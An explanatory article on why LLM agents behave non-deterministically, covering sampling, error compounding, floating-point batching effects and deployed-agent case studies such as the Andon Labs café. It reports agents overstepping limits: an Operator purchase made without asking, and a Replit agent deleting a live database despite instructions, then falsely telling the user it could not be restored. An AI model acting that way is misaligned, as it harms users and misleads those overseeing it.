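# Non-determinism in LLM agents and the estimation of their possible actions before deployment

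## How an agent's behaviour becomes a probability distribution

An LLM agent is a large language model run in a loop, in which it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and place orders. The software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory is called the scaffold. An agent can act differently each time it gets the same task, which engineers call non-determinism. This makes it hard to predict before release what the agent might do. A run, which is one execution of a task from start to finish, shows only one thing the agent could have done. Developers want to know the outcome distribution, which gives the probabilities of all the results the agent could produce under stated conditions. The main concern is the distribution's tail, which contains the rare and extreme results, such as an order for 200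 printers from an office that wanted 2.

### Tokens, scores and sampling

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. For whatever text it has in front of it, the model computes a score for every token on the list, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

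$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is a setting called the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A program called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again for the next position. Sampling means picking a token at random according to the probabilities. The decoder gives each token a share of the interval from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, draws a pseudo-random number in that interval, and picks the token whose share contains the number. Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, that chance enters at this draw. Given the same text and exactly the same arithmetic, the model produces the same scores every time.

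Suppose an agent is filling in the quantity on an order and has only three candidate tokens: "2" with a score of 8, "20" with a score of 4 and "200" with a score of 1. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 2,981, 54.6 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the middle row below.

| Temperature | "2" | "20" | "200" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 0.00008% |
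| 1 | 98.1% | 1.8% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 11.6% | 2.6% |

At a given temperature, the odds between two tokens depend only on the gap between their scores, $p_i/p_j = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$. Halving the temperature squares these odds, which takes the odds of "200" against "2" from about 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 1.2 million. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. At temperature 1, an agent that reached this exact position 10,000 times a day would write "20" about 180 times and "200" about nine times.

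One reason to sample is that greedy decoding, which always chooses the likeliest next token, often produces repetitive text. Another is that some agents perform better with sampling. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on a standard set of 500 software problems. With their simpler scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Temperature made no significant difference for another model, Devstral-2.

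Top-k and top-p sampling are compromises. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen share. With the share at 99%, the example above would keep "2" and "20" but drop "200". Developers may not have these controls, though. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, so developers cannot turn sampling off on those models.

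### From tokens to runs

A different token usually changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change what an agent does, because the scaffold searches the agent's text for tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to act, with a tool name and arguments such as a product and a quantity. The scaffold carries out the call, appends the result to the text, and returns the text to the model to continue. This repeats until the model stops calling tools or the scaffold reaches a limit.

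The full record of a run, everything the model wrote and everything the tools returned, is its trajectory. Its probability has a simple form. Let $h_r$ stand for the history before round $r$ (the opening instructions and all that followed), $Y_r$ for what the model writes in that round, and $O_r$ for what comes back. Then for a trajectory $\tau$ of $R$ rounds

$$P(\tau) = \prod_{r=1}^{R} P_{\text{model}}(Y_r \mid h_r)\; P_{\text{env}}(O_r \mid h_r, Y_r)$$

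and each model term is itself a product of next-token probabilities from the softmax:

$$P_{\text{model}}(Y_r \mid h_r) = \prod_{n} p(y_{r,n} \mid h_r,\, y_{r,1}, \dots, y_{r,n-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it does not assume independence. If the scaffold trims or summarises old text, the model term depends on the trimmed version. The model terms describe the system the developer chose, and the environment terms describe the world it acts in, including the supplier's website, the database, and the colleague who may or may not answer a message.

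Every later factor is conditioned on the history $h_r$, so one early token alters all the probabilities after it. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which a customer asks for a refund. The model's next word could start an order lookup (63.7%), an escalation to a human (20.2%), a clarifying question (14.2%) or a refusal (1.9%). Depending on which is drawn, the next entry in the history could be an order record, a reply from the human or an annoyed reply from the customer, and the rest of the run builds on that entry.

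Bjarnason and colleagues observed this in a real task, in which the model Qwen3-32B attempted the same change to Django, an open-source web framework, in two separate runs. The outputs matched for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" for a certain piece of code and the other with "Let me check" the source, a difference that would not have looked important to a reader. In the "search" run, the model looked inside a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the "check" run, it looked through a whole directory, interpreted the code more accurately and succeeded. The temperature was 0 and no tool had yet replied when the outputs diverged, so only small numerical differences in the computation could have caused the divergence.

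### Four sources of variation

That case shows why it helps to distinguish the four sources of variation. A remedy for one often has no effect on the others.

Sampling is the deliberate source of non-determinism, and in principle a developer can replay it exactly. Two copies of a model with the same text, settings, arithmetic and random seed (the number that starts the pseudo-random sequence) will write the same thing. But a fixed seed replays only one draw, so a developer who sees the agent order 2 printers learns that the random number fell within the 98.1%, but not what the agent would do in the other 1.9% of draws.

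Numerical differences come from the machines that run the model, where the scores for one request can shift slightly depending on the other requests in the same batch. These differences are visible through an API. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows the next-token probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 varying over two weeks in response to the one-letter prompt "x".

An agent's environment can change between runs. Prices change, a page fails to load, stock runs out, or another person edits the file. Fixing the random seed doesn't control any of this. Testers can hold the environment constant by recording the tools' replies and playing them back, but the test then shows only how the agent behaves given those replies.

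The last source is the context, meaning the text the model receives before it acts. Two users rarely word a request identically. The scaffold may also retrieve different documents, load different memories or offer a different list of tools, so the model's input can differ even when the task appears to be the same. Even spacing, punctuation and the order of examples can noticeably change a model's performance, according to earlier work that Bjarnason and colleagues review. The distinction between context and environment depends on timing, because whatever a tool returns in one round is part of the context in the next.

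### One input, or all the inputs met in use

Context differs from the other sources in an important way: it changes which distribution the run is a draw from. Hold the input fixed and repeat, and the results trace out a distribution over outputs. Let the input vary as it does among real users, and there is a second distribution, over inputs. The chance of a bad event in use combines the two:

$$P(\text{event}) = \sum_{c} D(c)\, q(c)$$

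where $D(c)$ is how often input $c$ turns up and $q(c)$ is the chance that one run on it produces the event. For a single query to a model, the second quantity goes by the name of elicitation probability.

Most safety tests try many inputs and take one output from each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled many outputs from each input instead. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using greedy decoding, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

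They then reworded each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1.3 in ten million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording, but a 28% chance with the worst rewording, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". These are single chat answers from small models, graded by an automatic judge, and an agent's tool calls could be more or less sensitive to wording. Still, testing only one wording could greatly underestimate the risk. If 999 users in 1,000 typed the original and one typed the rewording, the average risk would be about 0.028%, roughly two thousand times the estimate for the original, and almost all of it would come from the reworded request.

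### Why nobody can read off the distribution over runs

The distribution for a single token is easy to obtain. The model already computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and some commercial services return the probabilities of the most likely candidates. Someone who stopped the ordering agent just before it wrote the quantity could read the 0.09% probability of "200" directly.

This does not work for a whole run, first because there are too many possible sequences. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of only 20 tokens, and a run can easily contain thousands of tokens.

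It is possible to take one recorded trajectory and multiply up its model terms, but the answer is of little use. A run of 2,000 tokens, each of which had a comfortable 90% probability, has a probability of about $10^{-92}$. Every particular run is absurdly unlikely, the boring ones included. The useful quantity is the probability of an action, and that is a sum over all the trajectories that contain it:

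$$P(\text{action}) = \sum_{\tau \text{ containing the action}} P(\tau)$$

An agent can arrive at an order for 200 printers by many routes. It might compare three suppliers or none, word its steps differently, and place the order in round 4 or round 40. Each route has its own history and therefore its own probabilities, and there is no known shortcut for adding them up. The probabilities of the environment's responses, such as what a supplier's website will return on a given day, are also mostly unknown. Some of the model's own text may be missing too. Claude Opus 5 returns no reasoning text by default, and a developer who asks for it gets a summary.

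The sum over routes also matters because a costly action can be a very probable token at the end of an improbable history. The printer example can show this with some invented numbers. The 0.09% assumed that everything had gone well up to that point. Now suppose that in one run in a thousand the agent has earlier misread a product page and concluded that the office needs 200 printers, and that in those runs it writes "200" with a probability of 90%. This route adds 0.1% × 90% = 0.09% to the total, as much as the unlucky draw does. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 almost eliminates the unlucky draw. If a confusing page causes the misreading, however, the same change leaves the misreading in place and makes the wrong quantity even more likely to follow. Inspecting token probabilities along a normal run will not reveal this route.

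What remains is to run the agent many times and count how often the action occurs, which statisticians call a Monte Carlo estimate.

### How small chances add up over a long run

Long runs give small chances many opportunities. Take an agent that needs 200 steps for a task, and suppose that each step carries a 0.1% chance of a consequential slip, meaning one that changes the result and not just the wording. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one slip in the run is

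$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{200} \approx 18\%$$

If steps are independent, an agent that is right 99.9% of the time at each step goes wrong in nearly one in five runs of about 200 steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that an agent with step accuracy $p$ can complete tasks of up to about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps with a success probability of at least $s$. An agent therefore has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, or 693 steps at 99.9%. Their derivation assumes constant accuracy, independent steps and no self-correction. They offer it only for intuition, and their own experiments contradict it.

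In real runs, an agent's mistakes cluster together. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,518 agent runs of up to 200 steps, with labels marking the mistakes. In software engineering, agents made mistakes on 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step and 40.4% of the steps that followed a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

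It is worth being careful about what this does to the 18%. The exact formula, which Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, is

$$P(\text{no failure in } N \text{ steps}) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} (1 - \lambda_t)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the chance that the first failure comes at step $t$, given none before. If 0.1% is the rate on steps with a clean record behind them, the 18% stands however badly things go afterwards, and clustering only means that the runs with one slip tend to have several. If 0.1% is instead an average over all steps of all runs, clean and derailed alike, then clustering packs the same number of slips into fewer runs and the chance of at least one falls. It can never exceed 200 × 0.1% = 20%, whatever the dependence, so on this reading independence is close to the worst case for how often something goes wrong, though not for how wrong it goes.

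Based on the software-engineering figures, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run if the chance of an error depended only on the previous step. If errors were independent at that rate, about 25% of 28-step runs (the average length) would have none. With the clustering that Rahman and colleagues measured, about 43% would have none.

The reason slips cluster is less clear. Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier mistakes cause later ones. Their models only had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, and the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. However, models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected, and many current agents run on such models. Some of the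 clustering in real runs may therefore have another cause. Wang and colleagues point out that errors are not randomly assigned to runs, so hard tasks could produce strings of mistakes without one mistake causing the next.

The independent model can also greatly underestimate success. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test built from chains of dependent requests to software services, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. If subtasks succeeded independently at that rate, all twenty in a 20-part chain would succeed about 35% of the time, but GPT-5.5 passed 72.7% of these chains. The number of chains was small and part of the gap comes from the grading, but even the lower end of the 90% interval (45.5% to 90.9%) is above 35%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and describes outcomes as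 closer to bimodal, with runs either going well or failing badly.

Real runs also differ from the simple formula because agents can recover from errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a run that can be clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated one has a 5% chance of irreversible failure. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent in a contaminated run has a 25% chance per step of noticing and repairing the error, about 60% survive. These parameters are illustrative. The agent has to repair the error while it is still only in the agent's own notes. Once the supplier has accepted and shipped an order for 200 printers, the run has irreversibly failed.

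## Unintended bulk orders and other surprises in deployed agents

The order for 200 printers is a made-up example, but agents with real budgets have done similar things. The best documented case comes from a Stockholm café that opened in April 2026. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents businesses to run and observes the results, had an agent called Mona manage the café using Google's Gemini. People made the coffee, and Mona did nearly everything else.

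### The Stockholm café

PBS reports that Andon Labs gave the agent short instructions to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details by itself, and ask for new tools if it needed them. The agent then arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and Indeed, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It could message the baristas on Slack, email suppliers and interview job applicants by voice. According to Business Today (2026), it worked on a 30-minute cycle, so it would have had 48 chances a day to buy something if the cycle ran around the clock.

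*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the purchases. In the first week of stocking up, the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no stove. When the staff told it they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves, nine litres of coconut milk and industrial-sized bin bags. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". After a mistake, the agent often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. Willison thinks the experiment was unethical because those suppliers had never agreed to take part.

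*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent also ordered too much bread on some days, and on others missed the ordering deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

By mid-May the café had sold about $5,700 of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of a budget of about $21,000. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that in June a screen on the café's wall showed 18,486 kronor left from a starting 300,000 (about $28,000). Landymore attributes the loss to needless supplies. That is hard to believe, since 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves would normally cost a few hundred dollars wholesale, and Andon Labs' staff pointed to setup costs. The café is therefore poor evidence that absurd orders can ruin a business, though it is good evidence that an agent can place them.

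By the time of that visit, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, had noticed that the agent now checked the café's stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. But it had not bought any cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key or door code. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the agent's token costs equalled or exceeded the takings.

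### Other unrequested purchases and deletions

Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco, run by an agent called Luna, which opened a few days before the café. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna started with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, and lists "large unnecessary orders" among its early mistakes. One of these orders was for too many toilet seat covers, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from a different company, so the problem was not limited to Gemini. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) describes how Luna dismissed a worker in August who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had lost track of a policy it had written and needed to be reminded of it first.

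Before the shops, Andon Labs ran vending machines in technology companies' offices. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven of them and describes a "Happy Hour" in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold every item for $1. The agent agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1, and another customer asked for a thousand of those credits. The agent offered $1,000 of credit for $1,000, then raised the credit to $50,000 when the customer told it to do the maths correctly. It cancelled the Happy Hour orders only after someone asked whether the scheme was financially viable.

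Agents that work on a computer have taken other actions that nobody requested. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and fees, without asking him. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes. It deleted his live database and then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. In 2026 an agent ran up a $6,531 bill with Amazon's cloud service while trying to join a hobbyists' computer network, according to AI News Digest's *AI Agent Burns $6,531 on AWS* (2026).

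The napkin order was a normal action in the wrong amount. Operator's purchase and the Replit deletion were actions the user had not requested, and a tester who looked only for unusual quantities would have missed both. An approval step can catch either kind of error. One of the vending agents drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its algorithms, for a customer who pretended to have a million dollars to spend, and a human reviewer stopped it. A hard spending limit would cap the loss from a purchase, but it would not have protected Lemkin's database.

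### Three explanations of a bulk order

Three things could lead an agent to buy 6,000 napkins for a small café. The order may be a rare draw, like the "200" in the printer example. The model may usually buy too much in this kind of situation. Or the agent may have lacked information, and its order would have been reasonable if the facts had been as they appeared in its context.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributes the unintended orders to the limited context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. When old orders drop out of it, she told reporters, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". Six thousand napkins might then be the total of a dozen orders of 500, each sensible to an agent that can't see the others. A misread pack size could have the same effect, although Petersson's explanation concerns memory. If a wholesaler sells gloves in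 cases of 1,000 and the agent mistakes a case for a box of 100, it might order three cases expecting 300 gloves and receive 3,000.

The explanations lead to different predictions about what the agent would do if we restored the exact text in the model's context just before the order and ran the model from there many times.

| Explanation | Same text again | Same text with the missing fact added |
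|---|---|---|
| Rare draw | Nearly always a sensible quantity | Still a sensible quantity |
| Tendency to over-order | Usually too much | Still too much |
| Missing information | Usually too much | Usually a sensible quantity |

Twenty repeats would be a fairly strong test of the first explanation. If the bulk order had a 1 in 1,000 chance, it would have only about a 2% chance of appearing at all in twenty repeats. If the agent over-orders 80% of the time in that position, the bulk order would appear about 16 times. But repetition can't distinguish a tendency from missing information, because the text has the same gaps each time. To tell them apart, a tester has to edit the text, for example by restoring the forgotten orders or writing "1,000 per case" next to the gloves.

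The result also depends on where the repeats begin. If the agent misread something at ten in the morning and placed a bulk order at noon because of it, nearly all repeats from just before noon would produce the order, while repeats from nine o'clock might rarely produce it. The order would look like a strong tendency in the first set and like bad luck in the second. Both results would be accurate, because the first measures the chance of the order given the misreading and the second also includes the chance of the misreading.

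Rerunning the café agent's decisions would require a copy of the whole deployment from that time, including the agent's memory and the suppliers' replies. Without that copy, the only evidence is the pattern of the agent's actions.

That pattern counts heavily against rare draws. Staff described over-ordering to Business Today as a recurring issue, and the reports name at least seven products that the café had too much of or no use for: eggs, canned tomatoes, napkins, gloves, coconut milk, bin bags and first-aid kits. Suppose the agent placed 200 orders in its first weeks, which is an invented figure, and that each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being absurd. The expected number of absurd orders is 0.2, and the chance of seven or more is

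$$\sum_{k=7}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.001^k\, 0.999^{200-k} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}$$

Several of the products could have been in the same basket, but the chance of even four absurd orders would be only about 1 in 18,000.

Orders in one deployment are not independent, however. Early on, the agent could by bad luck have written itself a note that buying in bulk saves money, then read the note before every later purchase, so a single rare draw would produce a long series of bulk orders. The pattern therefore rules out separate bad luck on each order, but not one unlucky event near the start. The large orders in San Francisco make that less likely, since two agents on different models would both have had to be unlucky.

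The bread orders are the best evidence that the agent was missing information. It bought too much bread on some days and none in time on others, whereas a tendency to over-order should produce errors in only one direction. An agent that has lost its record of past orders could make both errors, by repeating an order it can't see or by assuming that it has already placed one. Andon Labs found a related problem with its vending machine agents, which sometimes gave customers false information about their orders. This could happen when the correct information no longer fitted in the context window or when the agent did not use a tool to check.

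Forgotten orders do not explain everything. The agent bought the eggs in the first week, when it had few earlier orders to forget. It may not have known that the kitchen had no stove, but after the staff told it, its next idea was to put the eggs in an oven, where they might explode. It knew that fresh tomatoes spoiled too fast, but drew a bad conclusion from this. It had planned the size of the tomato order, so a slip in writing the number is unlikely. These two purchases look like poor judgement, which would probably recur in the same situation. The deletion of Lemkin's database is also hard to attribute to missing information, unless his instruction had dropped out of the agent's context.

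The change of model doesn't show whether Gemini had a tendency to over-order or lacked information. The complaints shifted from too many supplies to too few buns, which fits a tendency that Gemini had and GPT-5.5 does not. But GPT-5.5 also counts the stock, so it has less need to remember what it bought, and the missing-information account fits the shift equally well. Other things had changed by June too. The money was nearly gone, which is a good reason to buy less, and the café had already received 6,000 napkins and didn't need more. A fair test would have given both models the same week with the same stockroom and bank balance.

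Missing information combined with poor judgement fits what happened at the café better than a series of rare draws. The cause affects how testers can find such behaviour before release. If the cause is a gap in the context, a tester who recreates the gap may see the bulk order within a few runs, but one whose trial runs are too short to fill the context window may never see it. If the cause is a rare draw, testers will probably need a very large number of runs to see it.

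### Why the café gives no failure rate

The café shows that an agent with a plain instruction to make a profit, a real budget and ordinary supplier accounts can buy thousands of items that nobody needs. It is stronger evidence that this happens in practice than any laboratory test could be. Before giving an agent a company credit card, a developer can test for the same problems: bulk orders of consumables, orders for ingredients the kitchen can't cook, orders repeated after a long gap, and deliveries to a locked door.

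That developer can't learn from it how often to expect such orders. Calculating a rate requires the total number of purchasing decisions, including the ones that went well. Seven absurd orders would be 3.5% of 200 decisions, but only 0.35% of 2,000. A 30-minute cycle allows about 1,400 decisions a month, if leaving the stock alone counts as a decision. It probably should, because some of the café's failures were orders that the agent did not place.

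The numerator is also unreliable, because people pass on the stories that are funny or alarming. The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents recorded the café within two weeks of its opening, in *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026). Correct orders go unreported, and so do small errors, such as an order for 10% too many cups. Accounts of how the business was doing also varied. In mid-May Landymore described a café on its way out of business, and within days PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported that it had earned 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks. Even basic quantities don't always match. In Farrant's *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (2026), a barista says there were 15 kg of canned tomatoes, while Andon Labs gives 22.5 kg.

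If Andon Labs published every order the agent ever placed, that would solve both of these problems, but there would still be only one history. All the orders came from one agent with one memory, one set of suppliers and one group of baristas who pushed back when it made a mistake. If a single early note caused all seven absurd orders, they are closer to one observation than to seven. An agent in a second café, with the same model and instructions, might never write that note, or might write it on the first day. A developer who plans to release thousands of copies of an agent needs to know how much two such cafés would differ, which can't be learned from the first café alone.

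The setting also affects the rate, because it determines which inputs an agent receives. The vending machines received very unusual ones because they stood in the offices of AI and technology companies, where several customers tried to fool the agents on most days. Andon Labs welcomed this as free safety testing but acknowledged that it made the test less realistic. A machine in a hospital corridor would make far fewer mistakes such as selling cars for $1. The café may have had the opposite bias, because its staff knew that an AI was in charge and had reason to question its orders. An agent in a large purchasing department might place the same order without anyone noticing until it was delivered.

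Finally, Andon Labs changed the model within about two months, so most of the famous purchases were made by an agent that no longer runs the café. Even an exact failure rate for the Gemini version would not carry over to GPT-5.5, which makes different mistakes. The company's main business is testing models before their release. For that work, it runs Vending-Bench, its simulated vending-machine business, hundreds of times rather than relying on a single run, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

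## Why outputs differ even when random sampling is switched off

At temperature 0, a model should always produce the same text for the same prompt, but in practice it often doesn't. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024), five models answered the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature 0, and accuracy on some tasks varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. GPT-4o did not write the same text all ten times for any of 100 college mathematics questions. The researchers could only guess at the reason, because other companies ran the models. Their one clue was that Llama-3-8B gave repeatable results when they ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations.

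*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains why outputs differ, starting with how computers add numbers. Most later work builds on this explanation.

### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. They round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1,012. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and the same happens with each remaining 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair again gives 1,000, but the second gives 8, and their sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

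Language models often run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which rounds numbers more coarsely than the 32-bit format FP32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In FP32, both orders give about 1.0043.

### Why the order changes

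A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many small processors that work at the same time. The older explanation for varying outputs is that these processors finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their partial sums as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues gave this explanation, and Willison (2025) wrote that he had believed it too.

He's post argues that this explanation is mostly wrong. Adding partial sums as they arrive requires an operation called an atomic add, which the computation of a language model's scores usually doesn't use. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gives the same result to the last bit every time.

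Servers process many users' requests together in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the computing routines (called kernels) divide up their sums differently depending on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone, two processors share its sum, each adding one pair. When there are four requests, each processor has enough work without sharing, so it adds all four numbers of a request from left to right. With the numbers above, the same user would get 1,010 at a quiet time and 1,000 at a busy one. An identical batch would give an identical result, but users can't see or control who else is on the server, so the variation looks random to them.

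Atil and colleagues' clue fits this account, because if the arrival order of partial sums caused the differences, the outputs of a model on a private machine should have varied as well. The older explanation may still apply in places. vLLM is a popular open-source program for serving models, and its documentation page *Batch Invariance* indicates that the default code uses atomic adds for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model.

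Besides batch size, load can also change how a server splits a long prompt into chunks and whether it reuses stored calculations for text it has already processed. This reuse matters for agents because the scaffold sends the growing history back to the model in every round. Some models also route each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) points out that in these models, the other requests in the batch can affect which experts a token uses, which is a bigger change than a rounding error.

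### From a rounding error to a different text

A rounding error is usually too small to change which token has the highest score, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. When the same model answered the same question on a different setup, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

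BF16 rounding can explain a shift this large. By the softmax formula at temperature 1, the first pair of probabilities corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between the two scores, which is exactly the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the scores were in that range, they were one rounding step apart in one setup and practically tied in the other.

In the printer example, "2" scored 4 points above "20" and 7 points above "200". An error of an eighth of a point can't close either gap, so rounding would almost never turn "2" directly into "200". It can still do so indirectly, by changing an unimportant word much earlier. In the Django task, "search" and "check" had scores close enough for rounding to swap them, and only one of them led to a working fix.

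In his main experiment, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts. All of them were the same for the first 102 tokens and first differed in how they named Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and eight "New York City". The most common text appeared only 78 times, so the 992 must have split again many times later.

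The lab then repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 texts were identical, which is strong evidence for the batching explanation.

Once two texts differ, they rarely line up again. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens per response. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, but almost none did after the first mismatch. They compared the texts position by position, so one extra word makes everything after it count as different, even if the meaning is the same. Final answers change much less often. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server, and answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

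### Precision, hardware and long answers

To measure how much the hardware matters, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before answering. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, the figures were 1.7 points and 211 tokens. Long answers have more places where the two most likely tokens can be nearly tied, and Yuan and colleagues found that such near-ties were common in the reasoning models. Agents also write long texts, so they probably have the same problem.

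The 9-point figure comes from a competition with only 30 problems, so it amounts to fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. More than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere, but most of those differences in wording did not change the result.

In FP32, only 2.2% of the answers to the 500 problems diverged. But FP32 needs twice the memory and time of BF16, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores most weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Higher precision makes divergence less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the order of addition still changes. Batch-invariant kernels keep the order the same, so they work even at low precision.

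### Which servers now offer repeatable outputs

Keeping the order fixed slows the server because the kernels can't adapt to the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another open-source server, with an average slowdown of 34%. The slowdown can be much larger on a shared server. Gond and colleagues had SGLang process 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The deterministic mode slowed all of them, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

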